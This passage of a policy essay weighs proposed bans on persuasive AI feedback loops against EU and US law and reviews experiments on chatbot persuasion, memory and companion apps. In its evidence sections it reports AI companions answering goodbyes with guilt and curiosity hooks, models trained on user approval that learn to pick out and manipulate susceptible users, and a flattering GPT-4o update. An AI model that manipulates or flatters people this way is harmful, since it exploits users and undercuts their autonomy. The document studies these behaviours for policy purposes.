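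A customer gives signals even when she types nothing. Cohen explains that advertising platforms already use clicks, views and purchases to refine their predictions. *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods* says more generally that personalisation uses people's actions as inputs. A law could also treat the customer's messages as a forbidden sensor, but an assistant needs to read them to help her find a vacuum cleaner.

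A sensor ban would still help her hide how much she wants the machine. In a text chat, she can keep that to herself and ask for a discount. She has much less control over her pulse or pupil size, and an assistant that could measure them might infer that she would pay full price.

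## The case against any such ban

A law that treated a customer's messages as a forbidden sensor would stop a shopping assistant from helping her. Opponents of new bans expect every version to cause similar problems. Some think existing law is enough, while others would rather rely on disclosure, lawsuits or human oversight.

### Useful conversations also adapt

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he feels better and will stop taking his antibiotics. The chatbot advises him to ask his doctor first. He replies that the tablets make him sick, so it says a pharmacist may be able to help with that. The chatbot has changed its argument in response to his reaction, to steer him towards a decision he hadn't asked for help with. Rosenberg's CEPA wording forbids this, and his January 2026 wording allows it only if the man has opted in. Where this is forbidden, the chatbot would have to drop the subject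 or repeat itself.

Teachers and nurses adapt in the same way, and a system that can't adapt will be worse at both informing and persuading people. A single sentence often does both, as when learning the true figure of $28 a year made the customer more likely to buy.

Rules on personalised feeds can also reach further than their drafters intended. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, considered the state's law restricting "addictive feeds" for minors. Judge Nelson (2025), in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, wrote that the court could only guess at the law's full scope, and wondered whether it covered the websites of ESPN, the Wall Street Journal, Airbnb and Chess.com.

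Supporters of a ban can reply by limiting it to loops that serve a paying third party. The antibiotics chatbot would then be lawful and the sponsored shopping assistant would not. This narrower ban is easier to defend because it covers much less, but it would miss harmful systems that have no sponsor, such as the flattering version of GPT-4o.

### Companies need to know the rule in advance

A company that runs an AI shopping assistant can't check each sales pitch against a ban on manipulation, because the assistant writes new sentences for every customer and no employee reads them first.

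Cheong (2024), in *AI Manipulation and Individual Autonomy*, defines AI manipulation as subtle and covert influence on people's thoughts, decisions or beliefs without their full awareness. The change may be slight and gradual, and nobody needs to have intended it. Cheong offers this definition to help understand the problem, and thinks that eliminating AI manipulation entirely is unrealistic. If a ban used this definition, it would cover almost any chatbot, since few users are fully aware of how one affects them. A cautious company might then make its assistant blander, even when the assistant ought to warn a customer against a bad purchase.

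American courts strike down a law as too vague if it doesn't give a person of ordinary intelligence fair notice of what it forbids, or if its standards are so loose that they invite seriously discriminatory enforcement. The trade association NetChoice raised this objection to California's feeds law and called the word "addictive" pejorative. Nelson accepted that a law that simply prohibited "addictive" algorithms might be vague. But California defines an addictive feed by the data that goes into it, so companies know the criterion, even if some cases are close.

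Drafters can avoid vagueness by defining a forbidden loop by its inputs, but this strengthens the objection that the ban is too broad, because helpful and harmful systems use the same inputs. Limiting the ban to "manipulative" loops to spare the helpful ones makes it vague again. Supporters of general bans can point out that the EU's 2005 consumer directive already forbids "misleading" practices, and that traders have learned from court decisions what the word means. Those decisions are more useful to a lawyer checking an advertising slogan than to one responsible for thousands of different conversations a day.

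### Missing clinical evidence

The day after the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, ITIF published a statement by Patrick Grady, its head of European tech policy. Grady says social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that nobody can diagnose it, as the EU's own research acknowledges. He adds that the Commission could cite no clinical evidence that the features it calls addictive cause addiction, and that it confuses addiction with attention. If doctors can't identify the condition, regulators will struggle to show that autoplay causes it. Grady expects enforcement to be arbitrary and inconsistent.

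The Commission's supporters can answer that the proposal depends on compulsive or excessive use, which doesn't require a diagnosis. Legislators also restrict many practices that make nobody ill, such as subscriptions that are hard to cancel. In the California case, Nelson treated the label "addictive" as a policy question for the legislature, whether or not it matches a scientific definition. That ruling lets California use the word, but it isn't evidence that feeds harm teenagers.

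Goutbeek (2025), in *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth to tackle Big Tech*, cites research linking each additional hour of daily social media use to a 13% higher risk of depression among adolescents. The figure doesn't settle the dispute, because unhappy teenagers may spend more time online, and because it measures hours of use rather than the effect of any one feature. Grady's objection is therefore serious for laws that name features, but it matters much less for bans on persuasion. The customer who bought the vacuum cleaner wasn't addicted to anything, and a ban on adaptive sales pitches needs evidence about how such pitches affect choices.

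### Laws that already apply

EU law already deals with much of what the shopping assistant might do wrong. Consumer law covers invented shortages and probably the hidden sponsor, while data-protection law governs the platform's note about guarantees. DigitalEurope, whose members include Meta and TikTok, argues that the problems come from "inconsistent and insufficient enforcement", not from gaps in the law. *Addicted to the algorithm* (2026), Corporate Europe Observatory's critical account of the industry's lobbying, quotes this argument and reports that the European Tech Alliance, which represents companies such as Spotify and Booking, warned that another layer of rules would hurt competitiveness.

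New laws can also conflict with older ones. Goutbeek, who supports new prohibitions, concedes this and gives an example. The AI Act encourages companies to use sensitive data to test their systems for bias, but data-protection law may give them no valid legal basis for doing so.

He replies that enforcement is slow partly because of how the existing laws are written. Companies can litigate for years over whether harm was "significant" or manipulation "material". By November 2025, the Commission had reached a final decision in only one of the four investigations into TikTok it had opened since the start of 2024. That investigation concerned a programme that paid users for screen time, and TikTok quickly withdrew the programme. The features that had prompted the first investigation were still in place.

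The TikTok cases support both sides. The Commission got rid of the payment programme under existing law. But the programme was a single, easily described product that TikTok could switch off, and the Commission made much slower progress against the design of the feed as a whole.

Data-protection law has another limit. Cheong points out that people give AI systems personal information willingly, and that a system can exploit their weaknesses while staying close to the purpose they agreed to. The customer mentioned her budget so that the assistant could help her shop, and the platform can say that it used her remark for that purpose.

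Even if regulators enforced every existing law perfectly, the shopping assistant could disclose its sponsor, tell the truth and still adapt its pitch until she bought the $280 machine. People who call a new ban redundant generally see nothing wrong with this, but Rosenberg objects to it, so better enforcement alone would not satisfy him.

### Why a rule about choosing words may restrict speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution prevents the government from abridging freedom of speech. Because it restricts only the government, a user can't invoke it against a company's chatbot, but the company may be able to invoke it against a law. When a law restricts speech because of its content, courts apply *strict scrutiny*, under which the state must show that the law is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. Content-neutral laws face an easier test, *intermediate scrutiny*.

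A ban on feedback loops could affect a company's speech without forbidding any particular words, because it would limit the information the company may use to choose them. A law against using reader surveys to choose headlines would also forbid no particular words, but it would plainly affect what a newspaper printed.

The closest Supreme Court precedent is *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Vermont had barred drug manufacturers from using pharmacy records that showed which drugs each doctor prescribed for marketing, unless the doctor consented. Sales representatives had used the records to tailor their pitches to individual doctors, much as the shopping assistant uses the platform's note to open with a guarantee. The Court struck down the restrictions because they singled out marketing and marketers. Under this precedent, a court could also strike down Rosenberg's proposed ban on records of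 which persuasive tactics work on which person, even though it looks like a privacy rule.

His exceptions for adaptive persuasion in medicine, health and education might add to the problem, because a court could say they favour some subjects over others. A ban limited to sales pitches might do better in California. Nelson held that the feeds law's exception for sites limited to commercial transactions and consumer reviews did not make the law content-based, because the Supreme Court has treated rules on solicitation as neutral. He called it a close question. Courts also protect commercial speech less than political speech, and they do not protect misleading advertising.

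### What *Moody v. NetChoice* left open

Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 that limited how large platforms could remove or demote users' posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered the full range of services the laws covered. But most of the justices agreed that a platform engages in expression when it compiles and curates other people's posts under its own content standards, as a newspaper editor does.

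The majority explained in a footnote that it was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online" and give people what they appear to want. Justice Barrett also raised doubts about such feeds in a separate opinion. A ban on feedback loops would affect these systems most.

The litigation continues. According to Masnick, of the technology blog Techdirt, the Florida judge refused in June 2026 to rule for either side without a trial, but repeated that the First Amendment protects content moderation.

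### California's feeds law in court

NetChoice challenged California's law on behalf of its members, and in September 2025 the Ninth Circuit let most of it stand. Judge Nelson described a spectrum in which an algorithm that promotes a platform's own message is probably speech, while one that only reflects users' revealed preferences probably isn't. Judges therefore have to examine each platform's algorithm, so NetChoice could not bring the free-speech claim for its members without their participation. NetChoice objected in its *Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2025) that this approach gave courts no workable test for when a feed is expressive.

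The court did block a provision that hid from minors the number of "likes" on a post. A like count conveys particular information, so hiding it restricted content. California could have encouraged voluntary filters instead.

Meta, TikTok and Google then sued separately. Meta (2025) argued that its feeds are the same edited compilations that *Moody* protects. In August 2026, Judge Davila (2026), in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, rejected that argument for now. Meta's system estimates how likely a user is to like a post, comment on it or finish a video, and combines the estimates into one ranking score. The companies said the resulting feed carries the message that they think the user will find this content interesting. Davila replied that the companies let the algorithm determine what "this content" is, so a feed full of cat videos doesn't show whether anyone running the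 company likes cats. He called such a feed "merely a mirror" of users' perceived interests. In his view, employees' choice of engagement as the system's goal was not a message either.

EPIC (2026), a privacy group that had supported California in court, welcomed the ruling and described features that maximise engagement as a content-agnostic choice. Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights*, called the ruling a blow to the platforms' rights and to minors' ability to find lawful content efficiently. Users' own rights are a separate ground for challenging the law. Mackey (2026), in *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights*, describes a brief in which the Electronic Frontier Foundation and two other organisations argue that the law stops teenagers from receiving other people's recommended speech. Nelson answered a similar complaint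 by saying that minors can still search for any post or follow its creator.

Davila also refused to suspend the feed rules during the appeal because the companies had not shown that complying would cause them irreparable harm, as MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026) reported. In September the companies asked the Ninth Circuit to block enforcement, according to MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026). The appeal is pending.

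The ruling supports a ban on persuasive chatbots less than it might seem to. The companies had relied on *Sorrell*, and Davila agreed that information about an audience can make an expressive message more compelling. He set the point aside because the feeds had no such message. The shopping assistant, however, conveys the message that the customer should buy the sponsor's vacuum cleaner. A system that conveys no message of its own may therefore be easier to regulate in America than one designed to persuade its users.

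### Chatbot output in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Megan Garcia sued the company behind the companion app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide following months of intensive conversations with its chatbots. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the chatbots' words were protected speech.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to proceed. She was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbots' output as speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should qualify. She did accept that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. She also allowed product-liability claims about defects in the app's design, rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed.

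The companies and the family agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will review the trial judge's reasoning in that case. Her provisional ruling doesn't bind other courts, and a better argument could still succeed, such as one from a company that can show it told its chatbot what to advocate.

### Does an AI editor deserve less protection?

In *Machine Manipulation* (University of Colorado Law Review), Peters argues that courts should protect editing by AI less than editing by people. When a new medium appears, Peters writes, the Supreme Court asks how it affects the values behind free speech, including democratic self-government, a marketplace of ideas in which people can look for truth, and individual autonomy. A system that uses behavioural data to change people's preferences works against these values, even if a newspaper editor who selects stories does not.

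Peters also argues that when a company delegates to models the decision about which posts a reader sees, it gives up some of the autonomy that editorial rights exist to protect. Facebook's system feeds thousands of signals about users and posts into hundreds of models, and a further model combines their predictions into a score. No editor chooses in advance which post a particular reader will see.

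The argument about control applies better to a video feed than to the shopping assistant, because the sponsor decided what the assistant should recommend and delegated only the wording, as companies do when they hire human salespeople. Nelson wrote that an algorithm is more likely to be expressive the more it carries out human editorial directions. The argument about manipulation applies to the assistant, but a court that accepted it would want proof that the assistant manipulates people, which a ban on the loop itself was supposed to make unnecessary.

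### Disclosure

Opponents of bans often prefer to tell people what a system is doing and let them decide. Rosenberg's disclosure rule would make the shopping assistant reveal its sponsor but let it keep adapting its pitch. Once the customer knew who was paying, she might ask for models from other brands. The assistant could still keep its note about guarantees, though a law could also make it show her the note. A message such as "You tend to buy products with long guarantees" might make her more wary than a general notice about personalisation would.

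Companies also challenge disclosure laws, arguing that the state may not force them to speak. In 2024, Davila upheld most of California's law but blocked its requirement to report annually how many minors used a service, and the state did not appeal that part of the ruling. xAI is fighting a California law that requires AI companies to disclose what is in their training data. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that a district court refused to suspend that law. Meta has asked the Supreme Court to review Washington State's disclosure rules for political advertising, and Law360's *Meta Wins Stay Of Wash. Ad Case Amid High Court Cert. Bid* reports that a state judge paused an order to comply in the meantime.

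Cheong thinks the state should be able to require factual disclosures, because they don't force anyone to profess a belief. A notice naming the shopping assistant's sponsor is clearly factual.

### Lawsuits after harm

Under product liability law, a company pays when its defective product injures someone, and courts can apply that law without defining a forbidden loop. Plaintiffs can also demand internal documents that the public would not otherwise see. *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the Ninth Circuit let about 2,400 lawsuits over social media addiction proceed. The court did not decide whether the companies are protected by Section 230, a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post.

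A chatbot writes its own replies, so Section 230 may protect its maker less. *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that material a platform adds itself should instead gain First Amendment protection as the platform's own expression. The firm thinks Davila's ruling puts that trade-off in doubt, which could in principle leave a company with neither defence.

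Liability also has limits. A California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts over children's mental health, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. Cheong writes that lawsuits come after the damage, and that responsibility for an AI system's behaviour may be spread across data suppliers, model developers and the businesses that adapt their models. The Commission proposed easing this problem with a presumption that a company's breach of its duties had caused the harm, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

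Product liability would do almost nothing about the shopping assistant, because the vacuum cleaner works and nobody was hurt. American product-liability law generally leaves purely financial losses to contract and consumer law, and no lawyer would take a case over $80 unless many customers could sue together. Even then, the customers would need to allege a wrong, such as the hidden sponsorship.

### Human oversight

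Cheong proposes ongoing human oversight, partly through "AI Subject Review Boards" modeled on the boards that review academic research on human subjects. A university researcher would normally need such a board's approval to test sales arguments on shoppers, but a company that runs the same experiment as product development usually doesn't. Cheong also suggests professional ethics rules for AI developers, similar to those for doctors and lawyers.

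A review board could examine the shopping assistant before launch and again after each retraining. It might accept live adaptation but object to training on completed sales, and ask the company to count a sale as a success only if the customer was still satisfied a month later. An engineer bound by ethics rules could refuse to build a system that hid its sponsor. Neither the board nor the engineer would have to draw a line between persuasion and manipulation for every product on the market.

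This flexibility depends on the company's cooperation. If the board's advice is voluntary, a company that earns money from each sale can ignore it. If the law makes approval compulsory, officials or their appointees will be deciding which persuasive systems companies may offer the public, and the company will have grounds for another First Amendment challenge.

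## Does adapting to a person's reactions make AI more persuasive or more harmful?

The case for banning feedback loops is strongest if an AI system that adapts to a person is more influential or more harmful than the same system using a fixed message. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) gives reasons to expect this. A chatbot can adjust its manipulation to each reply, and over a long exchange it can influence someone in steps too small to notice. But none of the leading experiments tests adaptation alone. Researchers have usually changed something else at the same time, such as the amount of information people received or the model's instructions.

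### The fast loop: reactions within one conversation

*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) came closest. Its 24 participants wore a virtual-reality headset that measured heart rate and pupil size, and each had four spoken conversations with a chatbot built on GPT-4 Turbo. The chatbot argued against opinions the participants had picked themselves. In two conversations, the researchers passed the headset's measurements to the model after every reply. In the other two they didn't, though the headset looked and felt the same. Participants learned about the sensing only halfway through.

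While the sensing was secret, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the measurements and 2.33 when it didn't. Across all four conversations, they moved towards the chatbot's view in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements, compared with 12 of 46 without them. (The researchers left out three conversations that began from a neutral opinion.)

These differences are large, but the measurements may not have caused them. The sensing version of the chatbot had both the measurements and instructions to infer the participant's state, choose a tone and adapt, while the other version had neither. In a pilot, judges noticed emotional adaptation in 99.6% of their judgements when the chatbot had both, 15.1% when it had only the instructions and 2.8% when it had only the measurements. The pilot shows that the combination changes what the chatbot writes, but not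 that the changes suit the person.

The sensing version also asked fewer questions. On average, 68% of its replies in a conversation contained a question mark, compared with 92% for the other version. A more assertive chatbot might persuade people better even without heart-rate data. Researchers could test this by keeping the same instructions but giving the model another participant's heart rate. If that worked equally well, using the person's own heart rate would not make the chatbot any more persuasive.

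Both versions of the chatbot could also respond to what participants said. The experiment therefore tests the effect of adding a sensor to a chatbot that already has a fast feedback loop, so it is more relevant to a ban on sensors than to a ban on adaptive conversation.

Salvi and colleagues' e-book experiment is more informative about the conversational loop itself because it had five groups, not just the two that produced the headline figures.

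| What readers used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

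Both the neutral chatbot and the persuasive one could respond to a reader's wishes. Replacing the search page with the neutral chatbot raised the sponsored share by 4.4 points, which could be due to chance. Telling the chatbot to persuade raised it by another 34.4 points. The chatbot's goal, which control theory calls the reference, therefore made far more difference than the presence of a conversation.

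The chatbot's persuasiveness may still have depended on the conversation. It tailored its descriptions to the reader much more often for sponsored books than for others, and the more it did this, the more likely readers were to choose a sponsored book. But adding warnings about the unsponsored books and describing them flatly predicted readers' choices more strongly, and an ordinary web page could do both. No group saw a fixed page written to be as persuasive as the chatbot, so the experiment can't show how much adapting to the reader contributed.

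The study also provides little evidence of harm. Readers could swap their book for a dollar, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept the book about as often as everyone else. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the persuaded groups. Most readers who had wanted the book still wanted it, which would make it hard to prove significant harm under the AI Act.

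### Conversation against a fixed message

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) compared conversation with fixed text in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Most participants discussed an issue with a model that was trying to persuade them, while some read a 200-word message that a model had written. On a 100-point scale, conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions by 2.94 points (41%) more than its written message did. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points (52%). A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

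However, the conversations lasted nine minutes on average, while most people can read 200 words in about a minute, so the conversations had room for more arguments. Across all the study's experimental conditions, the number of checkable factual claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion. Conversation may therefore have worked better because participants received more evidence, even if the model made little use of their reactions.

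*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear gain from conversation. In two experiments with 3,681 Americans, GPT-4 argued about immigration or about teachers' political views in the classroom. Some participants read a general message and others read one tailored to them. The rest had a six-turn conversation, in which the model either argued directly or asked questions that encouraged them to find their own reasons to change their minds. Opinions moved by roughly 2.5 to 4 points in every group. The experiments were large enough to detect a two-point difference, so they should have detected a gain as big as the one in Britain.

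The two results may differ because Argyle and colleagues' model made much the same core arguments in each format. If conversation persuades mainly by adding facts, keeping the arguments constant would remove most of its advantage. But facts can't be the whole explanation, because the version that asked questions offered no new information and did about as well as the others. The American topics were also especially divisive, which may have contributed to the difference.

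Contests between AI and people don't show whether adapting to a person's reactions makes AI more persuasive, either. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI out-persuaded skilled persuaders in dialogues that typically lasted 14 minutes. But the experts could also adapt to their audience, and the researchers had told the AI to focus on providing information.

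A company could run the missing experiment on the shopping assistant. One group of customers would get the adaptive assistant, and the other would get three prepared messages in a fixed order, about the vacuum cleaner's suction, its ten-year guarantee and its cost of $28 a year. Both groups would see the same facts and spend about the same time reading, so any difference in sales would come from choosing the argument to fit the customer's reaction. If sales did not differ, a ban on the feedback loop would not reduce the sponsor's influence.

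### Why the findings on personal data differ

The Swiss debate experiment that Rosenberg cites has become standard evidence that AI persuades better when it knows its audience. The published version, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), describes 600 short debates with 900 participants. Half the opponents, whether GPT-4 or human, received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

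The well-known figure compares GPT-4 *with* this information to human opponents *without* it. The researchers convert the odds, which the published version puts at 81.2% higher for GPT-4, into a more intuitive number:

1.812 / (1 + 1.812) ≈ 0.644

When GPT-4 had personal information, it was more persuasive than the human in about 64% of the cases where the two differed in persuasiveness. Without that information, GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive than people.

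The original article also claimed that GPT-4 was more persuasive with personal information than without it. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) withdrew this claim in September 2026 because of a calculation error. The information raised GPT-4's odds by an estimated 48.7%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 2.9% fall to a 127.6% rise. By the same conversion, GPT-4 with the information would win about 60% of comparisons with GPT-4 without it, with a plausible range of 49% to 69%.

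Hackenburg and colleagues answer the same question much more precisely. They gave models participants' starting opinions and the reasons for them, and in some versions demographic details. This increased persuasion by 0.43 points on the 100-point scale (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). No method of personalisation added more than one point.

Most of the apparent conflict arises because the two results come from different comparisons. The 81.2% figure comes from comparing an informed AI with uninformed people, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues compared an informed AI with an uninformed one. The debate experiment was too small to settle that second comparison, with only 50 debates in each of its 12 combinations of opponent, information and topic.

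A real difference may remain. The researchers told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so its choice of argument mattered. A model with room for a dozen facts can include a few that don't persuade. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

Research on written messages is divided too. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found that messages tailored to the reader were no more persuasive overall than general ones, but in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, messages matched to people's psychological traits worked better. Reviews of this literature in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) call the findings mixed and conflicting. People's statements about persuasion can also differ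 from their behavior. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment with 407 people, the cues that changed persuasion didn't detectably change how much participants relied on the assistant.

Even a clear answer would be of little use to legislators considering feedback loops, because all these systems received the personal information in advance. A message written for a 40-year-old nurse is still open-loop if it doesn't change when she objects, although *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* describes such messages as a way to "close the loop". In the conversational experiments, the models without personal data could respond to objections just as well as the models with it. Weak effects from personal data are therefore evidence against fears about profiling, but these experiments didn't test the effect of the fast loop, in which a system adapts to a person's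 reactions.

### The medium loop: memory and repeated use

The best test of AI memory so far found that it made little difference. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) had 992 people ask an AI model for relationship advice on five consecutive days. The model received summaries of earlier conversations for one group, a profile based on a questionnaire for the second, and no information about the person for the third.

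People in all three groups felt closer to the model as the week went on and found it more competent and useful. Giving the model memory didn't speed this up. It also didn't make people accept more impossible suggestions in a test of overreliance, although exploratory analyses found tentative signs of smaller effects. Participants whose model had memory did accept somewhat more plausible suggestions, and the amount they revealed about themselves rose faster over the week.

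After five days, people whose model had no information about them were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. The same happened in the memory group but not in the questionnaire group. Because this possible harm also occurred without memory, a ban on storing conversations wouldn't have prevented it.

The experiment has an important limit for this debate because the models weren't trying to sell or promote anything. The Google DeepMind researchers had also told them not to intensify users' emotions, after a model did so in a pilot. Memory might matter more to a system with a sponsor. The platform's note that a certain customer is persuaded by guarantees is far more useful to a vacuum cleaner manufacturer than to someone advising her about her sister.

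Longer trials suggest that how a chatbot behaves matters more than whether it remembers. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a language model's internal workings to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. The friendlier versions joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed interest in the user. Each of 2,028 British adults talked to one assigned version every weekday for four weeks.

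At first, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the advantage had shrunk to four points, and people liked the relationship-seeking versions less than at the start. Yet they were sadder when conversations ended than people with the cold versions, by about six points on average, and this gap widened over the month. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health.

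The researchers also varied whether the model could see earlier conversations. This didn't change people's well-being or how appealing they found the model, though Akbulut and colleagues report that it did make the AI seem more like a friend than a tool. In this trial, a law against memory would have had less effect than a law limiting simulated affection.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers at OpenAI and MIT had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to one of three kinds of conversation. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it by the end, and socialised less. But participants chose how far to exceed the five minutes, so lonely people may have chatted more.

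The same problem affects studies of people who already use companion apps. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. According to its title, continued companionship predicts lower well-being through less contact with other people. The survey had no randomly assigned comparison group, and nearly two-thirds of the original users didn't return, although the researchers applied a statistical correction for this. *CoMPASS* (2026) cites several studies that link companions to loneliness, but also two in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial with 183 people in which word games were more habit-forming than an AI companion.

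### Saying goodbye to a companion

The clearest evidence that AI can react to users in harmful ways comes from how companion apps respond when users say goodbye. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then said goodbye. In 37% of cases the companion answered with an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at a secret it was about to share.

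The researchers then tried these tactics on 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. Manipulative replies increased people's engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Anger and curiosity, not enjoyment, explained the effect. In a final experiment, the tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app and speak badly of it.

This happens on apps built for long relationships, but the tactic works within a single conversation. The companion detects a goodbye and responds in a way that delays it. This fits the first three steps of Rosenberg's loop but requires very little adaptation. A programmer could get much the same result with a fixed rule that answers "goodbye" with "Before you go, there's something I want to tell you." Legislators could ban guilt-inducing farewells by name, as Goutbeek suggests, without deciding whether the companion runs a feedback loop.

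The final experiment also shows why the choice of objective matters. A company that trains its companion to lengthen each session would favour these replies. If it instead measured how many users remained after six months, it might not favour them, because they anger users.

### The slow loop: training on people's reactions

Hackenburg and colleagues built something close to a slow loop for persuasion. They used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a *reward model*, a second AI model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's opinion. In new conversations, the chatbot drafted at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

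This method raised the persuasiveness of two open-source models by 2.32 points on average, about five times the gain from using personal data. The smaller model could run on a laptop, and its persuasive effect rose from roughly six points to nine, matching or beating a version of GPT-4o. Commercial models that their developers had already trained extensively gained only 0.63 points. The share of accurate claims in the open-source models' conversations fell by 2.22 percentage points, although nobody had trained them to mislead.

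Even here, it is unclear how much the gain depended on adapting to the individual. The reward model used the preceding conversation, so it could have learned which reply suits which objection. It could also have learned that replies with more facts tend to persuade everyone, and the chosen replies contained more claims. Giving the reward model participants' personal details made little difference, which fits the second explanation better.

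An earlier study of such training, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), trained language models to win approval from simulated users. Some of these users approved of harmful behaviour, such as a chatbot acting as a therapist encouraging them to take drugs, and the models learned to behave that way with them. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, a model could learn to recognise them from what they wrote and manipulate them, while treating the other 98% properly.

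This result is a problem for laws based on average effects, because the average customer's experience barely changes if 2% of customers receive manipulative advice. Under the AI Act, the Commission is willing to consider effects on specific individuals, which would help, but a regulator would first have to find those individuals. Using another AI model to filter out harmful training examples helped in some experiments, but in others the manipulation became subtler. The researchers also used simulated users designed to reward bad behaviour, so the study shows what this kind of training can produce but is weak evidence of how often it happens.

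The flattering GPT-4o update shows that the slow loop can go wrong in a real product. OpenAI says it did not test specifically for flattery before release. The company first tried to limit the damage by changing the model's general instructions, then withdrew the update. It later promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even when the A/B tests look good.

The episode is incomplete evidence. The update combined several changes, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs-up signal contributed, and nobody measured harm to users.

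Kirk and colleagues' trial suggests why an episode like this could happen again. Developers usually collect ratings straight after short conversations, when relationship-seeking chatbots have their greatest advantage. Training on those ratings would favour relationship-seeking, which people later value less and find harder to give up. The researchers also compared 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones scored higher on relationship-seeking, by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. They did not establish that user ratings caused the trend.

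### Which loop a ban should target

On this evidence, the slow loop is the most dangerous of the three. It clearly increased persuasion, in simulations it led models to single out susceptible users, and it made a public chatbot flattering without anyone intending it. Yet most of Rosenberg's wordings would either not cover it or leave unclear whether they do.

A law aimed at the slow loop would have to restrict what companies train their models to maximise. Legislators could forbid training that rewards a model for changing users' beliefs, making a sponsor's sale or keeping people in a conversation. Banning all training on user feedback would go too far, since developers also use it to find wrong answers and unhelpful replies. The narrower ban would cover the shopping assistant's retraining on completed sales, but it wouldn't have covered GPT-4o, because OpenAI trained that model on approval.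 For that case, requiring companies to measure how users fare after several weeks would be more useful than banning a particular objective.

Support for a separate ban on the fast loop is weaker. The e-book experiment shows that a chatbot with a sponsor can be very persuasive, but Goutbeek's ban on paid influence would deal with that directly. Legislators could still prohibit adaptive sales pitches as a precaution, but this would restrict useful conversations based only on a plausible theory, and a US court applying strict scrutiny would probably require stronger evidence.

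For the medium loop, the trials support rules on simulated affection and manipulative farewells more than a general ban on memory. Evidence is missing on systems that remember which sales arguments work on a customer and use them for months. Companies that already hold both the conversations and the sales records are best placed to study this.

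## Can the forbidden loop be told apart from ordinary personalisation?

A ban on persuasive feedback loops should not cover navigation systems, maths tutors or most online shops, though many of them measure what people do and respond to it. Researchers can't give legislators an agreed distinction because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they still disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

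A drafter can still build a definition from several elements. The five obvious candidates are that the system measures people's reactions, adapts to those reactions, pursues an objective people didn't choose, conceals that objective, and is likely to harm them. A rule that requires all five would be narrow and easy to avoid, but dropping any of them would extend the rule to products that few people want to ban.

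### When a chatbot counts as a closed loop

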